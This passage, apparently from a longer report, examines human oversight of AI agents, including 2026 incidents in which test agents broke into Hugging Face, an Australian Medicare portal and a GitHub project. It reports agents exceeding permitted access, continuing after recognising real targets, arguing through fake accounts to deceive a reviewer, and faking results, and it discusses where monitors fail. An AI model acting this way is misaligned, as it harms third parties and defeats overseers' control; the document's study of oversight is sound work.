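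Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem by showing users what the agent is doing and why. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and propose several such tools, alongside changes to how organisations assign the work. But they worry that an explanation helps only someone alert enough to examine it, and that a wrong one may increase trust when it should not. A clearer prompt would have helped the user faced with `python3 setup.py`, but not a user who had stopped reading prompts.

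The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. They answer that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training on human preferences can't make it happen if people prefer answers that discourage scrutiny. They add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which makes human feedback less effective at correcting the models. But this also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because an agent that learns less from human approvals also learns less from careless ones.

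### Who is responsible when nobody clicks "approve"?

If an agent deletes a company's customer database after a developer approved the command, the developer is the obvious person to blame. But the command may have been the 60th request of the day, a single line of code whose effect wasn't visible, and the experiment suggests that most people would have approved it too. The developer did make a mistake, but had much less control than the word "approved" implies, so this would be a good candidate for a moral crumple zone.

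If an automated checker allows the command instead, no person has approved that particular action, and it is harder to say that the developer caused the loss. The company that sells the agent built the checker, decided what it should block and made it the default. The company therefore had more control over the outcome than when the developer approved each command, and should carry more of the responsibility.

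Employers and developers would share the blame. Employers can turn off Claude Code's checker for their whole organisation, and they decide whether an agent can reach the customer database. The developer chose the task and may have known it was risky. A developer who deliberately switched off every safeguard would deserve more blame than one who accepted the default settings.

Anthropic tells users that the checker doesn't eliminate risk and that they should review high-stakes changes themselves. This is sensible advice, and reviewing a few important changes is far more realistic than reviewing everything. But after an accident, the company could cite the same warning to argue that the user should have been watching. Tesla made a similar argument about drivers who had been told to keep their hands on the wheel. Mitchell and colleagues complain that responsibility for oversight already falls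 almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it well.

Such a warning is fair only if the user could have followed it. If the agent pauses before it changes a live database and describes what it is about to delete, a user who ignores the description has little excuse. But if the deletion is one of several hundred actions the agent takes overnight, telling the user to review it only ensures that they get the blame if something goes wrong.

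## What did human oversight catch in the AI agent incidents of 2026?

Human oversight blocked the most serious attack in only one of the four main cases that came to light between July and September 2026, and that oversight came from outsiders. In the other three, developers learned days or months later that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers. The agents could act without approval, so these cases mostly show what happens without a human in the loop rather than how well reviewers perform. The organisations that ran the agents have so far taken most of the blame.

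### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told the police, but did not know who was responsible.

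OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. OpenAI lists them in its technical report of August 2026:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and notices agents using the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop.
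- **5 July:** After an outage, responders find that an intruder has gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They take it offline and rebuild it, and hacking evaluations resume on 7 July.
- **19 July:** Another alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin to stop the evaluation at 17:37.
- **20 July:** OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the on-call staff had a chance to intervene. Their advice looks poor in hindsight, but a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert during one may seem like a false alarm. The staff may also have lacked the authority to stop the activity. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" over pausing or ending such activity, which suggests staff did not know who could decide.

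OpenAI needed help from Hugging Face even to link its agents to the breach there. The 19 July alert concerned the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

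Nobody could have supervised these agents by reading their messages as they were sent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, or about ten a minute around the clock. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

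OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

OpenAI has accepted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was "no malicious intent". The Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and other states have asked the company to preserve documents.

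### Three breaches that Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review on 23 July and stopped all such evaluations that day. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, in incidents dating back to April. It notified them on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

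The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. In one of the three incidents, a public software registry's security system automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude uploaded it, but 15 systems had already run it. The removal did not lead Anthropic to the breach, which it found only in its July review.

Nobody seems to have been in a position to stop the breaches, because Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the logs would have exposed the problem sooner. The breaches came from six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At five minutes per run, one person would need more than six years of full-time work to read all the logs. A human reviewer would need software to pick out the suspicious runs, and would depend on its accuracy.

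### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, OpenAI discovered the access in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. OpenAI says the model did not access personal health records.

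Australian officials might never have found out about the breach on their own. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed with a suggestion at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that it "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Part of the delay was OpenAI's choice. Kwon said the company wanted to establish more of the facts before telling anyone. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts instead of calling a minister. People at OpenAI had noticed the problem by then, but the government didn't know about the breach and couldn't respond.

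Kwon apologised and said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even when it had only partial information. He also described a new alarm that sounds when a model in training uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. The week before the hearing, he said, the alarm had allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. The committee's chair called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable", and the federal government is considering whether it broke Australian law.

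### The malicious code that a student caught

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered its own incident much faster. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of them. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour.

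By then an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. AISI reports that a human maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, caught and rejected the code. Later reporting gives much of the credit to a bystander, whom SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. He warned the maintainer that the code contained malware.

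Two accounts run by the agent argued with Demir, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request.

Demir and the maintainer had advantages that the other people in these cases lacked. The code could not enter the project until the maintainer accepted it, so doing nothing was safe. OpenAI's on-call staff could not safely do nothing, because their evaluation would continue unless someone interrupted it. The maintainer also had no apparent need to decide quickly.

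Most importantly, Demir could check the code without relying on what its author said about it. Although the fake accounts could make him doubt his judgement, they had no effect on what the original code did when he ran it. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County could similarly compare a score with the family's records.

Demir's catch was still lucky, because nobody had assigned him to look for the malware. A job hunt led him to it, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026). Checking can also be risky. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report showing that the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment of an outside user who tested some of its code. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

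### How long did detection take?

These delays follow from the dates that the organisations have given.

| Case | Start | Time until the agents' operator knew | How those affected found out | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 days | Noticed it themselves within about 2 days | OpenAI's on-call staff, if they had acted on earlier warnings |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | April | At least 12 weeks | From Anthropic, if it could reach them | Apparently nobody |
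| Medicare portal | 18 June | At least 6 weeks | From OpenAI, after 12 weeks | Unclear |
| AISI's test runs | 25 July | 3 days | From Demir's warning, in the GitHub case | The maintainer |

Three of these discoveries are connected. Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI recognise that its own agents were responsible, and the attack then led OpenAI to discover the Medicare breach and Anthropic to discover its three incidents. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or not disclosed it, OpenAI and Anthropic might have taken much longer to find these other incidents. AISI made its discovery through its own monitoring.

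### Does "misconfiguration" explain what happened?

Anthropic attributes its incidents largely to a misconfiguration. It had told Claude that the test environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment, had left that access available. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend.

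This explains how Claude could reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why nobody noticed for months, or fully explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and reviewed the records more thoroughly. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, although in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

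AISI found errors in its set-up too. In some runs, the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the intended limits. But AISI says this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions. AISI had deliberately granted internet access, and admits it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models became more capable.

"Misconfiguration" is too vague a term for assigning responsibility. It could mean a wrong setting, which an engineer can answer for, or a decision to run powerful agents unsupervised, which only the organisation can answer for. Tracing the mistake to an outside partner doesn't settle who is responsible either, since the developer chose the partner and could have checked its work.

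Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. At least three developers' testing arrangements have now failed in this way within a few months, so it is hard to blame these incidents on one careless engineer or supplier.

### Did the blame fall on someone less powerful?

So far, these cases show little sign of a moral crumple zone. OpenAI's on-call staff are the closest equivalent to Elish's operators. They judged that an evaluation could continue, which turned out to be wrong. OpenAI reports their advice but does not present it as the cause of the attack. It plans to improve isolation, add monitoring, change how it trains models, and clarify procedures. The staff would have been a strong candidate for a moral crumple zone if OpenAI had disciplined them and changed nothing else.

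Irregular could also have taken the blame, as a supplier to a much larger company. Anthropic mentions the shared misunderstanding several times but says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". AISI likewise names its own design choices among the causes.

This may be partly because nobody had approved the agents' actions in most of these cases, so it was hard to blame any individual. The developers were also the obvious subject of the first headlines once they had disclosed what happened.

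Accepting responsibility in a blog post or at a hearing may cost a company much less than accepting legal liability. No court has ruled on any of these cases. It is also unclear how AISI and Anthropic should share responsibility for Mythos 5, since Anthropic built the model and AISI tested it with its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' questions about the incident.

At the Australian hearing, Kwon suggested that organisations there should invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible because criminals can use agents too, but it asks the organisations that OpenAI's agents breached to do more to prevent breaches. Kwon did not use it to excuse OpenAI.

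### How complete is the record?

Most of what we know about detection comes from the organisations whose detection failed. Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, so they could not confirm OpenAI's account of who noticed what. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, though Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

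More cases will probably emerge. OpenAI has told over 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and is using AI models to search around 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

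These cases come from training and testing, often with safeguards switched off, so they may not reflect how well developers supervise the products they sell. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the automated reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs OpenAI tested.

Successful oversight is also much less likely to become public, since a company that stops an evaluation in time has no victim to notify and little reason to publish a report. These incidents, like accident reports, therefore can't be used to calculate how often human oversight catches problems, and they probably make it look worse than it is. But Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed for months, so other failures may remain undiscovered.

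## What makes human review work better?

Human review works better when reviewers have the time, information and authority to disagree, and no reason to approve by default. Researchers have tested only some of the ways to achieve this, mostly in short experiments. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, in which radiologists working with an AI found 29% more breast cancers with 44% fewer readings.

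### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that reviewers effectively reduce risk only if they meet four conditions:

- They can change the outcome ("causal power"). A stop button that doesn't work gives them no such power.
- They know enough to recognise a danger and choose a response ("epistemic access").
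- They can decide what to do and then do it ("self-control"). People lack this if they are exhausted, or so bored that their minds wander.
- They want to reduce the risk ("fitting intentions").

Sterz and colleagues think the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. So a reviewer who lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent an error won't reliably prevent it and doesn't deserve the blame. But the conditions may hold in one case and not in the next, as happened with the hospital pharmacist in the first section. The fourth condition covers reviewers who could have stopped an error but didn't bother. Their review is also ineffective, but it's fair to blame them.

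The conditions are harder to use as a test in advance. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much knowledge is "sufficient", because overseeing a factory robot requires different knowledge from overseeing a university admissions tool. An inspector can check that a stop button works, but may not learn that a reviewer knew too little until an error gets through.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on these conditions but judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. To help diagnose failures, they sort the knowledge condition into three questions: whether the information is available, whether the reviewer notices it, and whether the reviewer interprets it correctly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no independent information. Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command on their screens, but most of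 them probably didn't notice it. Better training in interpretation wouldn't have helped either group much.

Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight across several people. A radiologist might correct a single AI report, while a developer watches for declining accuracy over thousands of reports and a compliance officer can demand that the developer retrain the system. This arrangement suits errors such as discrimination, which are hard to see in a single case. But when the researchers applied their framework to a hiring example, they found that two overseers might each leave the job to the other. The researchers tried the framework in four fields and found that it exposed gaps like this one, but they haven't shown that organisations using it make fewer mistakes.

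### Making reviewers think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts a person's quick acceptance of an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online participants. Each participant saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. In the three designs, participants had to:

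- make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, then decide whether to change it
- wait 30 seconds for the suggestion
- click a button if they wanted to see it

People in these groups relied on wrong suggestions less than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. They still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most.

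The first design is meant to prevent anchoring. Sterz and colleagues explain that a judge who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the facts that fit it. Reaching a view before seeing the score gives the judge something to compare it with.

Forced pauses don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found that forcing functions make automation bias worse. The results may be mixed because a pause gives people time but no new information. Most people can work out for themselves that rice contains more carbohydrate than spinach, but a prediction of violence is much harder to check.

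Asking reviewers the right question may work better than simply delaying them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before accepting the work, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to mental effort. Combining the two exercises may have had no benefit or even done harm.

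However, users thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its customers would probably pick the wrong one. Plans are a promising place to ask such questions, since Claude Code users already reject 39% of plans. But none of the participants in this study was trying to stop an agent from doing damage.

### Fewer and larger decisions

People tolerate a forced pause more easily five times a day than a hundred times. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest treating expert attention as a scarce resource. An organisation can specify in advance what an agent may do alone, use software to check anything that needs no judgement, and let the agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together. The developer with the broken payment form would then get one set of changes instead of 12 requests.

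Irreversible actions would still need approval beforehand. Batches can also grow too large, and a reviewer may skim 2,000 changed lines as carelessly as a stream of prompts.

Another approach is to select which outputs a person sees. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system produces a list of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the list has only one answer, the system uses it without human review. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. On some tasks, people are more accurate when they must choose from such a list than when they can pick any answer.

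Selection also limits what a reviewer can achieve:

share of errors stopped = share of errors sent to the reviewer × reviewer's catch rate

Suppose software sends a reviewer 90% of the errors, and the reviewer stops 80% of those. Together they stop 72% of all errors, which is better than a reviewer who sees everything but catches only half. But even a perfect reviewer could not stop more than 90%, because the other 10% never reach them.

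The evidence on whether people review agents better when they have fewer decisions to make is still indirect. People caught far more in Yan's short experiment than in Anthropic's longer sessions, but the two differed in more than the number of decisions.

### Breaks, practice and separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend changes to how organisations assign and manage the work. They draw on earlier research but do not test these changes.

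| Measure | Problem it should reduce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Fading attention | Anthropic's testers caught less later in a session; the remedy is untested with agents |
| Regular work without AI | Loss of skill | The Polish colonoscopy study suggests a loss; the remedy is untested |
| Practice with the system's mistakes | Failure to recognise errors | Some support from research on older automation |
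| Reviewers who gain nothing from approval | A motive to approve | Untested with agents |
| No speed or output targets | Pressure to approve quickly | Untested with agents |
| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when stakes rise | Unnoticed decline in care | New proposal, untested |
| Tracking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers tire | Agents that adapt to careless review | New proposal, untested |

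These measures can work against each other. Rotation gives reviewers a rest, but each new reviewer has to learn what the agent has been doing, much as Bainbridge's plant operators had to catch up before a shift. If reviewers change every half hour, they may spend much of their time catching up.

Separating reviewers from those who benefit has a similar drawback, because an outsider might know less about the work. The Allegheny screeners and the Duke nurses did well partly because they were close to the case. But an outsider would also have less reason to approve. The developer who approves an agent's actions usually wants the task finished, and Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a manager who must hire the best candidates while checking the hiring software for unfairness. It seems sensible to let the user review ordinary actions and bring in a second person for the few that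 could do serious harm.

Reviewers also need reasons to do the job well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work could encourage the right intentions, though it can't guarantee them. Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions could also help, but Sterz and colleagues warn that this can backfire if only those who overrule the system must file a report. A reviewer with a vague but justified doubt may then approve the output to avoid having to explain the doubt. An organisation could reduce this problem by asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including approvals.

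### Planted errors

Planting known errors directly measures how many of them reviewers catch. In airport baggage screening, software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in AI agents' output in the same way, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They would also test the agents, for instance by asking one to summarise a deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't.

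An organisation needs many planted errors to estimate a catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 50, the best estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. With 400 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would be about 55% to 65%. A large team can review that many quickly, but a single reviewer may take months.

Planted errors could also help reviewers catch more real ones by making errors less rare. In the earlier worked example of 10,000 actions, the stricter reviewer stopped about 100 harmless actions and 37% of the 10 dangerous ones. Suppose the organisation adds 90 planted errors, and the reviewer considers missing one as bad as missing a real danger. If the reviewer otherwise weighs misses and false alarms as before, the same model predicts that the catch rate would rise to about 80%, but that the reviewer would also stop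 about 1,200 harmless actions.

Real reviewers may not adjust this much. Evans and colleagues planted cancers among the cases that radiologists reviewed, roughly tripling the base rate, and the radiologists still missed 30% of the planted cancers.

The test's usefulness also depends on the planted errors. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, and a high catch rate for deleted folders is weak evidence that reviewers would catch subtle security flaws. The organisation must also make sure, as Anthropic did in its experiment, that the planted errors do no harm when reviewers miss them.

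### Sweden's trial of AI-supported breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared this with a system in which an AI first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read all the others, including those the AI classed as low risk.

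For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. This resembles the first of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, except that the radiologists could see the overall risk score from the start.

Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the readers. Readers who knew that cancer was rare among low-scoring examinations and common among high-scoring ones should be slower to raise false alarms in the first group and more alert in the second. Because people tend to miss rare targets, the researchers concentrated the cancers in a small group of examinations and told the readers which group it was.

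The table combines these results with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
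| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next round, or within two years. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, while others grew after the screening. Sensitivity here means the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI group.

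The trial found 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, a difference that could easily be chance, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its main aim, which was to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20% worse.

The increase in sensitivity is less likely to be chance, but it's hard to interpret. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round, and finding those sooner could help the patients. But some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and the least aggressive kind of early-stage growth was no more common in the AI group. Longer follow-up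 would show how many patients benefited.

The radiologists were told to call back every woman in the AI's highest-risk 1% or so unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 38.9%. This shows that they rejected many of the AI's warnings, although it doesn't show that they caught the cancers it overlooked. In the study by Taib and colleagues, British readers became worse at finding such cancers when they used AI. The same may have happened in Sweden, but if so, gains in other cases more than made up for it.

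The radiologists may also have improved with experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. By the end, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the system, though random variation could explain a change of this size.

The trial tested the whole arrangement, so we can't tell how much each part contributed. It also took place in one country, with one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* cautions that the results may not apply in other settings.

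### Why could this trial measure success?

MASAI could measure success because it randomly assigned women to two groups and could eventually check most of the screening results. Biopsies showed which of the women called back had cancer, and cancers that appeared over the next two years revealed many of the cases that radiologists had missed.

Few other deployments have both advantages. A job centre that scores unemployed people has no later test that reveals a person's true employability. An insurer could ask independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of denials, but if it counts only successful appeals, it learns nothing about patients who never appealed. Developers eventually find some of the bugs their reviewers missed, but a well-hidden security flaw may go unnoticed for years.

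The problem is worse for rarer outcomes. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to study an outcome that affected just under 2 in 1,000. For an outcome 100 times rarer, a similar trial would need about 10 million cases. No organisation could run such a trial for the worst accidents an AI agent might cause. An organisation could still randomly assign ordinary work to different kinds of review to measure common errors, and use planted errors to study rare ones. The results would be weaker evidence about actual disasters than MASAI's results are about actual cancers.

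### Can AI help the reviewer?

AI can help a reviewer if it makes errors easier to find. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out. It also cites a tool that splits a data analysis into smaller goals and assumptions that users can edit, which made the analysis easier for them to verify and correct.

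Summaries save more time, but if an agent takes 300 steps and then summarises them, the reviewer may end up checking the summary instead of the work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's account can differ from what it did, and suggest comparing the summary with the raw log. If another AI makes that comparison, the reviewer has to rely on that AI too. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also faced this problem.

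Critiques point the reviewer to possible faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports early results from OpenAI on a language model trained to criticise code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. So the people helped mainly by filtering out false alarms, which also seems to be what radiologists do best when they work with an AI.

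In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about a text that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote the text, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence that didn't depend on either debater's honesty. A debate about whether a plan is safe may not include evidence that is as easy to verify.

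In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues studied what happens when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one model oversaw another that was trying to get past it. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should win about ten games in eleven.

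They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

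The chances fall further as the gap grows. In the code game, which is the closest to reviewing a coding agent, the overseer would fail nine times in ten. But no people took part, and a human reviewer might have information that neither model has. The estimates also depend on curves fitted to artificial games. They don't show how often any real arrangement would catch deception, but they are a good reason to test AI-assisted review against a system that is trying to deceive the reviewer.

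### What do these measures cost?

The most obvious drawback of careful review is the time it takes. A 30-second pause before each of 100 requests would take 50 minutes of a developer's day, but pausing only before five important actions would take two and a half minutes. MASAI shows that review can improve without adding work, since AI allowed radiologists to use their second readings where cancer was most likely. That was possible because standard screening already used two readers, whereas a company that currently has no reviewers has no review time to save.

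Users also dislike being slowed down. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A software company that adds such a design may lose customers, and users may turn it off, as many Claude Code users have done with permission requests. Employers can require their staff to keep it on, but staff who resent being asked a question can type anything to get past it.

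Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking review times, overrides and missed planted errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. The data could also make it easier to blame reviewers. An employer that knows a reviewer's catch rate has fallen to 20% can shorten the shift, but it can also keep the record and use it against the reviewer when something goes wrong.

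If these measurements affect pay or job security, reviewers also have a reason to manipulate them. A reviewer who has to spend two minutes on each case can leave the window open while doing something else, and one who has to overrule the system 5% of the time can reject a few harmless items. Planted errors are harder to cheat as long as they look like real ones, but a reviewer whose bonus depends on catching them may stop anything remotely suspicious, so the employer also has to track the false alarm rate.

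## Would human review contain a highly capable AI?

Human review alone would probably not prevent a highly capable AI from doing serious harm that nobody authorised. If a reviewer stops 89% of dangerous actions, there is about a 69% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will get through. Review looks more promising for a small number of decisions that can wait for an expert to examine them. Nobody has measured how well people review systems far more capable than today's, so any forecast has to extrapolate from weaker systems and other kinds of work.

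### Who proposes human review, and for what?

Developers could require an agent to get a person's approval before it takes any irreversible action, such as deleting a database. Anthropic similarly advises Claude Code users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including human oversight, limits on what an agent can access, and the ability to interrupt it.

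OpenAI has people investigate alerts from software that monitors its models "so responders can intervene before incidents escalate", according to the company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). If the software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), those teams should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

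People could also sign off on the research and code that AI produces. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. In discussing self-improving AI systems, OpenAI wrote that "whether and how to proceed must depend on our ability to preserve human control", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

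OpenAI has since drafted guidelines for approving the training of its most advanced models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing such a training run. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would give approval, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

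Outside evaluators could check the developers' work. According to The Decoder, Amodei wants qualified third parties to test models for dangers that include cyberattacks and loss of control, and a government agency to have the power to block unsafe models. METR and Redwood Research have already worked with OpenAI's internal systems, spending three weeks in July and August 2026 testing how the company monitors its own models.

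Governments have made a narrower commitment about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons.

### The argument from past failures

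A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. Human review has failed because reviewers had too many cases, saw real dangers too rarely, had to decide too quickly, lacked authority or lacked information.
2. People who review a highly capable AI will work under the same conditions.
3. Their review will therefore fail too.

The first premise describes the failures well, but several conditions usually occurred together, so it's harder to say which one caused them. Weak authority is the least supported cause, since nearly all the reviewers in the earlier cases could formally disagree with the system. "Failed" also covers very different results. London's police officers rejected about half of the false facial recognition matches, which spared some innocent people a stop, but that catch rate would be too low for the last safeguard before a catastrophe.

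The second premise fits some of the proposals much better than others.

| Proposal | Volume | Rarity of real dangers | Speed | Authority | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving irreversible actions | Low, if software picks them out correctly | Still a problem | Actions can wait | Yes | Often the agent's own description |
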